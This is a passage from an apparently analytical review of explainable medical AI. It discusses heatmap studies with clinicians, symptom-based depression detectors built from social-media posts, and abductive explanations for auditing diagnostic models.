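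Some of the studies did look at performance. A think-aloud study tested what radiologists learned from working with a good or a poor system. Without explanations, the poor system taught them false lessons, and heatmaps reduced this effect. This result favours explanations, because the heatmaps helped with a system that was often wrong. In a study of neurological diagnosis, by contrast, clinicians found decision trees the most explainable of several formats, but those who rated explainability higher tended to perform worse. Gambetti and colleagues conclude that no single kind of explanation suits every clinician.

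### A biased model and 457 clinicians

Heatmaps had already failed a much larger test in a 2023 experiment published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants reviewed real cases of respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. For each case, they saw a chest X-ray and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. An AI model rated how likely each disease was, and the researchers randomly assigned half the participants to receive a heatmap with the model's rating.

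The clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them, so most of the benefit came from the predictions.

The researchers also showed the clinicians models that they had deliberately trained to be biased. One of these rated pneumonia as very likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, from about 73% to about 62%. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as bones with low density, which is a sign of age, but seeing them did not help the clinicians recover their accuracy. In one case, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the colours lay clearly outside the lungs.

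These heatmaps seem to have been faithful enough to the model to expose its flaw, so a lack of faithfulness cannot have been the main obstacle. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, says the problem is that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A coloured collarbone doesn't show that the model is estimating age. Clinicians could still have dismissed the prediction because pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, but evidently few did, since the heatmaps didn't limit the damage.

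The researchers chose how biased the models were, so the 11.3 points do not estimate the harm that real products do. The participants also judged written cases instead of treating patients. They were general hospital clinicians, and radiologists might have interpreted the heatmaps better. But the experiment was a fairly easy test because the heatmaps pointed outside the relevant organ, and a subtler flaw would presumably be harder to spot.

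### Brain scans and easier checks

Annotations did better in a study of bleeding inside the skull. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees reviewed 50 patients' head CT scans in three separate sessions, one without AI, one with AI predictions alone, and one with predictions and annotations on the scan. The annotations reduced underreliance on the AI and improved performance and confidence, particularly in difficult cases where there was a bleed.

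The same study appears to have since been published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Yesil (2026) reports in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that the participants included 50 radiologists and that the AI was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. For a reader who is right 75% of the time without help, this would raise the odds from 3:1 to about 5.5:1, or about 85% accuracy.

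The factor of 1.84 combines the effect of the advice with that of the annotations, although Yesil's headline attributes the improvement to explainable AI. The factor also leaves out the cases in which the AI was wrong. With the annotations, participants took about 1.8 seconds less per scan than without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Gaube and colleagues found that underreliance did more harm than overreliance. The mix of cases may explain part of this. With an AI that is right in 40 of 50 cases, a doctor has four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. A doctor who rejected 15% of the good advice and accepted 40% of the bad would wrongly reject the AI's advice six times and wrongly accept it four times. A less accurate system would change the balance. Still, the finding is a serious argument for persuasive explanations, because a doctor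 who ignores a mostly reliable system will miss bleeds that it found.

The annotations may have worked better than the pneumonia heatmaps because they were easier to check. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* summarises an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance when they were simpler than the task, or when participants earned money for correct answers. Explanations did not reduce it on hard tasks when they were as complex as the tasks. An annotation that marks a suspected bleed shows the doctor where to look, and fresh blood usually appears bright on a CT scan. A patch of colour over half a lung leaves the doctor with almost all the work of reading the X-ray.

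If this is right, the benefit comes from directing the doctor to evidence about the patient. An outline drawn by another radiologist would work just as well, although it would reveal nothing about the model's computation. The brain-scan results therefore support Grad-CAM only to the extent that its coarse maps can mark a small bleed as precisely as an outline does.

The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports an earlier experiment in which annotated advice significantly helped doctors who were not radiologists but did not significantly help radiologists. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* describes a study in which ten sonographers estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. A model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations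 that compared the image with typical examples made the sonographers more confident but did not increase their trust or reliance, and some performed worse, which an average over all ten would hide.

Cabitza and colleagues (2023) use the term "white-box paradox" for the failure of explanations to help. They tested AI support on 12 radiologists reading knee MRI scans and 44 people reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The support was useful overall, but explanations could have no effect or make performance worse. Experiments with language models in dermatology (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*) and radiology (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the form of the explanation may matter too.

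### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some of these failures may depend on when the doctor sees the advice. A doctor who sees it first may never examine the case independently, while one who sees it later may abandon a correct diagnosis. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment designed to measure both effects. In sessions at least a month apart, radiologists classified breast images on a scale of suspicion without AI, with AI, and with AI plus Grad-CAM heatmaps. Without telling them, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making the advice wrong but plausible. According to the headline, AI misled radiologists and made the error more persuasive.

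This is a better test than asking radiologists whether they like heatmaps, because the researchers know which advice they changed. The changes were also small, as real errors often are. But the error rate was much higher than a hospital would accept, and radiologists who saw that many errors in practice would probably become more suspicious.

One proposed remedy is to make doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in which over 300 medical professionals worked in this order, across six diagnostic settings including knee MRI, spinal X-rays, electrocardiograms and endoscopy. The AI's advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and appropriate reliance remained well below 50%. Participants failed more often by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

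Deciding first might even contribute to this, since people tend to defend decisions they have already made. The simulations cannot establish that, because everyone decided first, but they do show that deciding first is not enough to produce good reliance. A hospital also has to consider which kind of mistake it most wants to prevent. For a bleed in the brain, ignoring a correct alarm may be the greater danger, whereas in a screening programme with many false alarms, it may be better to encourage resistance to them.

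### Performance on similar past cases

A system can also help its users by reporting how reliable it has been. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, draw on a controlled study that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance to 272 participants. Showing how well the AI had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one improved decisions, and was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, which Gurney and colleagues call the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions.

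Suppose a system is right for 90% of all patients. For an 84-year-old with kidney disease, the software looks up the 20 most similar past patients whose diagnoses are now known and finds that the system was right for 12 of them. A doctor who saw only the overall accuracy would be more inclined to accept the prediction, but 60% accuracy on similar patients is a reason to check it, even if the system reports 97% confidence. The doctor still wouldn't know which diagnosis was right, but would know that the system often fails for patients like this one.

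A figure based on 20 similar patients is imprecise. If the system was right for 12 of them, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Including more patients narrows the range but makes them less similar. Someone has to decide what counts as similar. If a model fails on images from one old scanner and the software matches patients only by age and blood values, the figure will not show the problem. A hospital also needs to follow up its patients, because it cannot calculate the system's past accuracy without knowing who had the disease.

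The participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn how much to rely on a system through exposure to it rather than through explanations. In the QCancer experiments, by contrast, people felt they understood more than they did.

The result is promising but needs repeating with doctors. The abstract does not say whether its "participants" were clinicians, although the article makes recommendations for clinical software. The article appeared on 30 September 2026 in *Medical Research Archives*, the journal of the European Society of Medicine. The journal describes it as peer-reviewed, but the online record gives 25 September as the submission date, which would leave only five days for review unless that date refers to a later upload.

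### Explaining black boxes or replacing them

The results are mixed, and researchers disagree about whether hospitals should use post-hoc explanations at all. Rudin recommends interpretable models instead, because she argues that an imitation of a black box must be partly wrong. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out her case and those of two other groups. Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations provide only "ersatz" understanding, because they rationalise an output without giving the real reasons for it. Ghassemi and colleagues add that even a correct account of how a model reached its output would not show that the output is true. On this view, an explanation may reassure doctors about predictions they ought to question.

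The claim that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model covers two faults. LIME's explanations can be wrong about the model's output, whereas exact Shapley values add up to that output but hide interactions between inputs. Hatherley and colleagues overstate the critics' case when they write that any match between an explanation and the model's reasoning is due to chance. Grad-CAM maps change when researchers scramble the network's weights, which would be very surprising if the maps matched the model's reasoning only by chance.

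There is better evidence for the worry that heatmaps falsely reassure doctors. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an audit in which researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared heatmaps from four chest X-ray models with radiologists' markings. In typical cases, the heatmaps were no more accurate than a template showing where the disease usually appears. Two of the models located the disease from the patient's own image, but only in unusual cases. Radiologists also reviewed 124 cases, and their ratings of plausibility differed from the automatic measure of accuracy. They could find a broad, medically sensible map more convincing than a precise one. A heatmap could therefore reassure a doctor even if it would have looked much the same for another patient.

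Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations do not reproduce a model's reasoning. They point out that human experts' explanations often don't reproduce their mental processes either, and people rely on them anyway. This is true, but a colleague who explains a diagnosis usually mentions findings that others can check, and can answer questions about them. The brain-scan annotations also show findings that a doctor can check, although the doctor can't question them. A SHAP chart of values that the doctor has already seen provides no such findings, and the doctor can't question it either.

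Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations on three grounds. The first is that explanations can give users functional understanding, the ability to predict how the output would change if the input did. They cite experiments by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped users make such predictions. A scientific model that ignores friction can be useful even though it is literally false, and the same might be true of an approximate explanation of an AI system.

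SHAP is a poor example of this benefit, because two models with identical scores can respond differently to the same change, as the two invented pneumonia models do. Occlusion is a better example because its scores measure how the output changes when one feature changes, but most of the medical students in the QCancer experiments still misunderstood them. An explanation can support functional understanding if it is designed to show how the output changes with the inputs, but the most common kind does not reliably show this.

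The second ground is the accuracy of doctors and AI working together. Hatherley and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's predictions alone. Experts with explanations were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This is the improvement in reliance that the critics doubt, and the study found it among specialists doing a realistic task.

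The gain of 1.5 points in the respiratory-failure experiment supports this, but the results for the biased models do not. The clinicians in the Pavia COVID-19 study accepted most of the wrong predictions despite the explanations. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased automation bias, the habit of following a machine instead of looking for evidence, or made people and AI perform worse together. They claim only that explanations help under some conditions. The evidence supports that claim when expert readers use a system that is mostly right. It gives much less reason to expect that heatmaps will protect patients from a system with a consistent bias.

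Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence, and ask why critics hold machines to a higher standard. But a hospital deciding whether to display heatmaps needs to know whether its doctors make better decisions with the heatmap than with the prediction alone, which a comparison with human explanations does not show. The proposed safeguards, such as making doctors wait 30 seconds before the advice appears, also need to be tested for their effect on doctors' decisions.

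The third ground is that explanations help clinicians justify their decisions. A doctor might combine a heatmap with what Theunissen and Browning call an institutional explanation, which covers how the developers designed the system and what they did to avoid bias. Hatherley and colleagues would add information about the training data and known weaknesses. They argue that a justification can be good even if it does not match the real reason for a decision. For example, a manager might privately oppose a project because it threatens his job, but a lack of money would still be a good reason to reject it. They admit the drawback that the manager would not change his mind if money became available.

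The drawback is worse in diagnosis. A doctor could cite the risk factors listed with the neural network's false alarm to justify suspecting a heart attack, and they would sound reasonable to a colleague or a patient even though the prediction was wrong. The factors are evidence about the patient whether or not a model used them, and the doctor could have read them in the record. Most of the justification that the system adds would have to come from information about its reliability, and the similar-cases study suggests that a general accuracy figure is not specific enough. The experiments measured diagnoses, not the quality of clinicians' reasons, so they do not test this claim directly.

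This evidence does not show that replacing black boxes with interpretable models would solve the problem. The respiratory-failure experiment complicates both sides' arguments, because the heatmaps exposed the model's flaw but the clinicians still could not use them. An interpretable model with the rule "aged 80 or over: pneumonia likely" would make the same flaw much easier to see. But the neurology study in the survey by Gambetti and colleagues suggests that a format doctors find easy to understand does not necessarily improve their decisions. A fair test of Rudin's proposal would give similar groups of doctors either an interpretable model or an explained black box of equal accuracy, build the same flaw into both models, and count how often each group noticed it.

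## Explanations in terms of symptoms

A symptom-level explanation lists the recognised symptoms that a system found in a text, with the passages that support each one. Doctors can check this evidence, as they can the annotations on the brain scans. Researchers have developed such explanations mainly for depression, which psychiatrists diagnose from what patients say and how they behave, not from a scan or a blood test.

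### From passages to a diagnosis

The DSM-5, the standard psychiatric manual, lists nine symptoms of a major depressive episode. A diagnosis requires at least five of them during the same two weeks, including at least one of the two core symptoms, low mood and loss of interest or pleasure. The PHQ-9, a widely used questionnaire, covers the same nine symptoms, as Chen (2026) notes in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*.

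A system built on this list compares each passage of a person's text with a description of each symptom. It assigns each symptom a likelihood, keeps the supporting passages, and computes the diagnosis from the nine results. The design resembles a concept bottleneck model with symptoms as the concepts.

Suppose a woman writes to her doctor about her last two weeks, and a system returns the following (the note and the numbers are invented).

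| Symptom | Supporting or opposing passage | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood (core) | "my mood is fine" | 0.06 |
| Loss of interest or pleasure (core) | "choir is still the best part of my week" | 0.04 |
| Change in appetite or weight | "no appetite, and my trousers are loose" | 0.93 |
| Poor sleep or too much sleep | "awake from three every night" | 0.97 |
| Restlessness or slowed movement | none | 0.10 |
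| Fatigue | "worn out by lunchtime" | 0.95 |
| Guilt or worthlessness | "I feel awful about letting people down at work" | 0.71 |
| Poor concentration | "I read the same page four times" | 0.90 |
| Thoughts of death or suicide | none | 0.03 |

If the system counts every symptom with a likelihood above 0.5, she has five. Neither core symptom is among them, so she does not meet the rule, and her doctor has a reason to look for another cause, such as an overactive thyroid. The doctor can also correct the system. If the doctor decides that feeling awful about missed work is ordinary regret, the count falls to four.

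Word-importance scores would not show that the core symptoms are missing. A black-box classifier might return 0.80 for this note and highlight "awake", "worn out", "no appetite" and "awful". A doctor could easily accept the prediction because these are all plausible signs of depression. A man who has felt low every day and concentrates normally, but otherwise has the same symptoms as this patient, could have almost the same word-importance chart, although he meets the rule and she does not.

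SHAP would hide the requirement even if the classifier applied the rule perfectly. If the output is 1 for anyone who meets the rule and 0 for anyone else, and the reference patient has no symptoms, the man's output rises from 0 to 1 only when the last of his five symptoms is revealed. Each symptom comes last in a fifth of the possible orders, so each scores 0.20. The scores do not show that low mood is the one he could not replace with another symptom on the list. The woman's scores would all be 0, because no combination of her symptoms meets the rule.

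Counting symptoms also discards uncertainty. If five symptoms each have a likelihood of 0.6, the system counts all five as present. But if the symptoms are independent, the chance that the patient has all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The doctor therefore needs to see the likelihoods as well as the count.

### How the systems of 2022 to 2024 worked

*Semantic Similarity Models for Depression Severity Estimation* (Pérez, Warikoo and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that fills in the BDI-II, a questionnaire with 21 items scored from 0 to 3. For each item, the program finds relevant sentences in a person's Reddit posts and compares them with sentences by people whose answers are known. It chooses the answer by a vote among the closest matches, then adds up the answers to assign one of four levels of depression severity.

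The reader can follow every step, but the answers were often wrong. On test data from 2020, the version that judged severity best put 50% of people at the right level but answered only 35% of the items correctly. Random guessing among four options would get 25%. Errors can cancel out in the sum, for example if the program scores guilt two points too high and sleep two points too low. The explanation is then faithful to the computation but misstates the patient's symptoms. A clinician can find such mistakes by asking the patient, unlike those in an unfaithful heatmap.

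*A Simple and Flexible Modeling for Mental Disorder Detection* (Song, Shin and colleagues, 2023) compares a post with the DSM-5 description of each symptom and with questions from self-tests. The model then weights the nine similarities and adds them up. A strong match for one symptom can therefore make up for the absence of another, so the woman in the example could still count as depressed.

*They Look Like Each Other* (Mahdavinejad, Monadjemi and colleagues, 2024) presents ProtoDep, which classifies Twitter users. GPT-4 wrote example sentences for each of the nine symptoms, and an encoder turned the sentences and the tweets into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. Each symptom starts with seven prototypes near the average of its examples, and training moves them towards real tweets. ProtoDep treats the similarity between a tweet and these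 prototypes as the likelihood that the tweet expresses the symptom.

ProtoDep also learns typical depressed and non-depressed users and compares each new user with them. The prediction is a weighted sum of the new user's similarities to symptoms and to these typical users. But the comparison between users draws on the full content of their tweets, so information can reach the prediction without passing through any symptom, and a list of symptom likelihoods explains only part of the prediction.

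Dalal, Tilwani and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross Attention Approach to Diagnostic Explainability Using Clinical Practice Guidelines*, built the PHQ-9 questionnaire into a language model called PSAT. The model has nine attention blocks, one for each question. Each block weights the words of a post by how well they match phrases linked to its question. The researchers collected these phrases from clinical vocabularies and Urban Dictionary, a website of slang. A classifier combines the nine results, and GPT-3.5 turns the highlighted phrases into a paragraph.

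PSAT's blocks can show a clinician which questions the model attended to, but the doubts about attention weights apply here too. Mahdavinejad and colleagues found no significant association in their own system between the tweets with high attention weights and the tweets that mattered for correct classification.

*Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media* (Bao, Pérez and Parapar, 2023) presents detectors that quote passages from a post as evidence. In the one-step version, a language model classifies the post and then copies a passage from it, such as "I absolutely hate myself". In the two-step version, one model classifies the post and then a separately trained model picks the passage. The two versions performed about equally well. Neither version outputs the symptom's name, so the clinician has to work out which of the 21 BDI-II symptoms the passage expresses.

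*Depression Detection on Social Media with Large Language Models* by Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2024) presents DORIS, which uses GPT-3.5 to mark the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression in the posts that look most relevant. DORIS averages the marks for each symptom and feeds the averages to a classifier made of decision trees, along with numerical summaries of the user's posts and changes in mood.

### What the accuracy figures measure

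Most of these studies report F1, which combines precision P and sensitivity R into one figure, 2PR / (P + R).

| System | Data | Result | What experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Reddit users who had completed the BDI-II | Right severity level for 50% | Labelled example sentences |
| Song and colleagues | 85,377 Reddit posts, four disorders | F1 of 90% for depression | Guided the collection of self-test questions |
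| Bao and colleagues | 1,109 Reddit posts with symptoms, 1,998 without | F1 of 95% | Rated 209 quoted passages |
| Dalal and colleagues | 828 Reddit users; 2,003 Reddit posts | F1 of 59%; 62% | Wrote explanations for 15 posts |
| Mahdavinejad and colleagues | Five samples of about 4,200 Twitter users | F1 of 94% | No test of the explanations |
| Lan and colleagues | 20,000 social-media users, 1,000 of them depressed | F1 of 76% | No test of the explanations |

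These results cannot be used to rank the systems, because each dataset defines "depressed" differently. ProtoDep's depressed users had tweeted phrases such as "I've been diagnosed with depression", and its other users had never posted a tweet containing "depress". Unless the telltale tweets were removed, a simple word search would separate the two groups perfectly. Song and colleagues counted a post as depressed if it came from a depression forum, so their model could have learned how people write there. PSAT's comparison group included people who liked to discuss depression, which makes the test harder and may explain much of PSAT's lower score.

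There is better evidence that symptoms can contribute to a prediction. When Lan and colleagues removed the symptom labels from DORIS, its F1 fell from 76% to 69%. But ProtoDep shows that accuracy and meaningful symptoms can conflict. A variant trained differently reached an F1 of 99%, but its prototypes no longer represented their symptoms properly. A developer who cared only about accuracy would choose this variant and could still print the nine symptom names beside its output.

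### Where the symptom labels come from

Expert labels are expensive, so developers often use a language model to make them or to provide a starting point. ProtoDep had no symptom labels for individual tweets. During training, it assigned every tweet to the nearest of the nine symptoms, even if the tweet had nothing to do with depression. The prototypes matched an expert dictionary of depression terms fairly well, but those for low mood and loss of interest, the two symptoms on which the diagnostic rule depends most, also resembled the other symptoms. Mahdavinejad and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's examples caused this overlap.

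Human labels can also be wrong. Six mental-health professionals labelled PRIMATE, one of PSAT's datasets, and Dalal and colleagues report high agreement among them. But Chen reports that when another professional relabelled the posts, many of the labels for loss of interest or pleasure turned out to be false positives. In the earlier example, that one mistake would make five symptoms without a core symptom look like depression.

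Newer datasets have more detailed labels. For *ReDSM5* (2025), a licensed psychologist checked every sentence of 1,484 Reddit posts for the nine DSM-5 symptoms and wrote a short reason for each label. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) provides 1,017 posts in which clinicians marked the relevant passages and assigned them to 12 symptoms.

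But even a careful psychologist cannot ask a post's author questions. Chen allowed language models to mark each symptom as present, absent or unclear, and they chose "absent" in at most about 0.5% of judgements. When they did not mark a symptom as present, they nearly always marked it as unclear. If a post shows three symptoms and leaves six unclear, its author could have anything from three to nine. A clinician would settle this by asking about the other six, and about when each one began.

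Some researchers have therefore moved away from social media. *DepressLLM* (2025) criticises datasets whose labels come from people's inferences about posts rather than from a standard questionnaire, and trains its model on patients' narratives. The review *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes systems that analyse interviews of about 20 minutes with people who also completed the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts.

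Automatic symptom labels still vary in accuracy. *PAT* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 depressed users from each of two datasets. The users' posts supported the model's top-ranked symptom 90% of the time in one dataset but only 61% in the other, where about four in ten explanations therefore led with a symptom that the person had not expressed.

### Leaving the decision to a rule

Chen tested the whole design in September 2026 with three current language models and two sets of 706 Reddit posts that people had labelled for severity. The models either gave a severity label directly, reasoned about the symptoms before giving one, or marked the nine criteria with quotations and left the label to a counting rule. For the two larger models, counting agreed with the human labels no better than reasoning did when the thresholds came from the DSM-5 rather than the data.

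The models rarely invented evidence, since at least 97.7% of the larger models' quotations appeared word for word in the post. But counting still missed most of the severe cases. The table shows how many of the 50 severe posts from depression forums each approach placed in a lower category. The thresholds for counting were tuned on 600 labelled posts.

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning, then answer | Criteria, then count |
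|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13 | 10 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 9 | 16 | 49 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 17 | 19 | 36 |

The larger models found only about 2.3 symptoms per post, because people seldom describe five in one message. The counting rule was designed for an interview that covers all nine. The comparison slightly favors the models that answered directly, since they caught more of the severe posts partly by overrating severity in general. The severity labels are also based on people's judgments of the posts rather than psychiatric examinations of those who wrote them.

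In a further test, the models went through the same nine criteria but chose the label themselves, and Chen concludes that the counting caused the loss. If the model chooses the label, it will miss fewer severe cases, but the label no longer follows from the symptoms on the screen, so a clinician who corrects a symptom cannot tell whether the label should change. Counting also gave much more stable results when Chen repeated identical runs.

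None of the posts in this experiment had five symptoms without a core symptom. The woman in the example would therefore be unusual on Reddit, though perhaps less unusual in a clinic for people with physical illnesses that disturb sleep and appetite.

### Symptoms cited after the verdict

An explanation can mention symptoms and still be post-hoc. DORIS uses decision trees to produce a result, then gives GPT-3.5 that result and prompts the model to explain it. If the trees had produced the opposite result, DORIS would have used the same prompt to get a justification for it.

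Lan and colleagues print a generated explanation that bases a diagnosis of depression on agitation, low mood, weight loss and a wish for isolation over several months. Only three of these are on the DSM-5 list of symptoms, and a diagnosis requires five within the same two weeks. The medical vocabulary could easily convince readers who don't know this rule, though those who do can catch the error.

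PSAT identifies phrases in the post before classifying it, but GPT-3.5 writes the final paragraph and can change the meaning of those phrases. In one published example, a person writes of being "tired of failure" and of developing "poor eating habits" while working on a business idea. The explanation lists tiredness and poor appetite, both PHQ-9 symptoms, though neither is clear from the post as printed. Quoting the original passage next to each symptom, as Bao and colleagues do for their verdicts, would make such errors much easier to spot.

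### What clinicians have tested

Two psychologists and a speech therapist rated the passages quoted by Bao and colleagues' detector. They found 73%, 53% and 77% of the passages relevant, an average of 68%. All three judged 86 of the 209 passages relevant and 25 irrelevant, and they disagreed about the rest. The detector had also correctly flagged 209 posts, so the experts apparently saw no explanations of its false alarms. Its accuracy implies roughly 50 false alarms.

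Dalal and colleagues conclude that PSAT's explanations are at least as good as those of five psychology lecturers and professors. They used software to compare the writing style of the two sets, and calculated how closely the words matched PHQ-9 concepts (0.350 for PSAT and 0.346 for the humans), but did not ask anyone to judge the explanations. PSAT feeds the PHQ-9 concepts to GPT-3.5, so a high score was to be expected.

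Psychiatrists have taken part in some of the more recent tests. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) had three psychiatrists compare pairs of summaries without knowing which system had written them. They preferred the summaries from a model built around the PHQ-8, and these attributed fewer unsupported symptoms to the person. This is sounder than measuring word overlap, because the psychiatrists checked each summary against the interview.

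In *DepressionAgent* (2026), five psychiatrists reviewed a system's evidence and reasoning on 30 video blogs. Their ratings averaged 3.65 for the relevance of the evidence and 3.71 for coherence, but only 3.21 for clinical utility. The system mistook one speaker's educational remark about suicide risk for personal experience, and in another case it mistook watering eyes for distress.

These tests measured relevance, preference or perceived usefulness. They did not involve patients, and they do not show whether a list of symptoms helps clinicians make better diagnoses or notice more of the system's errors. There is even less evidence for ProtoDep and DORIS, whose developers assume that symptoms will help clinicians and leave the trials for later. The assumption is reasonable, because psychiatrists already know what insomnia is but have to be taught what a SHAP value is. However, the clinicians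 in Pavia also liked SHAP charts, and they still accepted most of the wrong predictions.

### Diseases without a list of symptoms

Explanations in terms of symptoms suit depression unusually well because depression is defined partly by a list of symptoms. Many other infections cause the same fever and cough as pneumonia, so counting symptoms would not be enough to diagnose it. Early melanoma and early cachexia may cause no recognisable symptoms.

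Song and colleagues extended their method to other psychiatric disorders, including generalised anxiety, borderline personality disorder and bipolar disorder, by replacing the symptom descriptions. Their bipolar model needed 17 symptoms, eight for mania and the same nine as for depression. A system that detects only the nine depression symptoms cannot distinguish a depressive episode in bipolar disorder from major depression, although the two often need different treatment.

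Even for depression, researchers use lists of 9, 12, 14 or 21 symptoms, and the choice affects what a system can find. One of the detectors that Bao and colleagues trained on a dataset with 14 symptoms found only 35 of 72 relevant posts in a dataset covering 21. The same kind of detector found 68 after training on the longer list. A clinician who saw no explanation for the other posts would not know whether the person had no symptoms or had symptoms the detector was not trained to find.

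## Explanations by sufficient findings, counterfactuals and arguments

Pneumonia has no official list of symptoms to count, but a doctor who suspects it can still ask which of the patient's findings the model's decision depended on. One kind of answer lists findings that guaranteed the decision, and another describes a change that would have reversed it. Both explain the decision (alarm or no alarm) instead of the probability behind it, so they depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. Researchers have also presented such explanations in sentences that imitate a doctor's argument for a diagnosis.

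### Findings that guarantee the decision

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of a patient's findings that guarantees the model's decision whatever the other findings are. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, give the definition for features with two values, such as fever or no fever. If x is the patient and Δ(x) is the model's decision, a set E of the patient's findings is an abductive explanation when

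Δ(x′) = Δ(x) for every possible patient x′ who has all the findings in E

and no smaller set within E has the same property. The absence of a symptom also counts as a finding.

A program can compute such a set as follows:

1. Start with all the patient's findings.
2. Remove one of them, and check whether any possible patient with the remaining findings would get a different decision.
3. If so, restore the finding. If not, leave it out.
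4. Do the same for each of the other findings in turn.

The patient with fever and low oxygen from the first pneumonia model now also has a cough, which the model ignores. The model returns 0.80, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.5. If the program removes fever, a patient with the remaining findings might have no fever and an output of 0.40, so the program restores fever. Removing low oxygen could lower the output to 0.30, so the program restores that too. Removing the cough doesn't change the output, so the abductive explanation is fever and low oxygen together.

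This patient's SHAP scores were 0.30 for fever and 0.40 for low oxygen in both pneumonia models. But in the second model, low oxygen alone gives an output of 0.50, which reaches the threshold, so the abductive explanation contains only low oxygen. From this, a doctor could see at once that the two models treat fever differently.

Abductive explanations also work for negative decisions. If a classifier applied the diagnostic rule for depression perfectly, the abductive explanation for the woman with neither core symptom would be "no low mood and no loss of interest", because nobody with those two findings can meet the rule. Her doctor would probably give the same explanation.

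A patient can have several abductive explanations. Suppose a model raises the alarm for low oxygen, or for fever and cough together, and a patient has all three. If the program removes fever first, it ends with low oxygen. If it removes low oxygen first, it ends with fever and cough. Both sets are minimal, even though one is longer, because removing any finding from either would break the guarantee. A doctor who sees only the first explanation could wrongly conclude that the alarm would stop if the patient's oxygen recovered.

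The guarantee covers only what the model predicts, and the prediction may be wrong. If a model is wrong about everyone with a certain pair of findings, an explanation citing that pair will look as firm as any other. Still, some flaws should become easier to see. If a model receives the patient's age and predicts pneumonia for everyone aged 80 or over, the explanation for an 84-year-old could be just "aged 80 or over".

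### Computing cost and length

The check in the second step can take a lot of computation. With 8 two-valued features, there are at most 256 possible patients to try, but with 22, as in the heart-attack data if every variable had two values, there are about 4.2 million. Logistic regression allows a shortcut. The program gives each removed feature whichever value pushes the total z furthest towards the opposite decision, and if the decision still stands, no other combination can change it. In general, neural networks have no such shortcut. Specialised software can sometimes prove the guarantee without trying every combination, but this becomes very hard for large networks. An explanation of a photograph might also consist of thousands of pixels.

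Even a simple rule can produce too many explanations to read. A patient with all nine symptoms of depression has 105 abductive explanations, one for every set of five symptoms that includes a core symptom. If a model adds up many small influences and the patient only just reaches the threshold, a single explanation may have to include nearly every finding that counted towards the alarm, and so repeat much of the patient's record.

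Explanations can also be long because the definition covers patients who could not exist. Suppose a model raises an alarm only if creatinine is high and the kidney estimate calculated from it is low. The explanation must list both to exclude an imaginary patient with high creatinine and a normal estimate. A program given the relation between the two values could drop one. Sonna and Grastien cite earlier work on extracting such background knowledge from the training data. Using it shortens explanations, but the guarantee then fails for a patient who breaks the assumed pattern, perhaps because of a laboratory error.

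### Auditing a model for critical symptoms

Sonna and Grastien use abductive explanations to check a whole model against clinical practice. They call a finding, or combination of findings, a critical property if it is enough on its own for a clinician to make a diagnosis, and they call a patient who has it a critical case. An abductive explanation is critical if it contains the whole critical property. The model's diagnosis of a critical case is aligned with clinical reasoning if it is positive and all of its abductive explanations are critical.

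The audit sorts the critical cases into three groups. A case is misclassified if the model's decision is negative. If the decision is positive, the program checks whether the patient's non-critical findings alone guarantee it. If they do, the model has a sufficient reason that includes none of the critical findings, and the case is misaligned. If they don't, the case is aligned.

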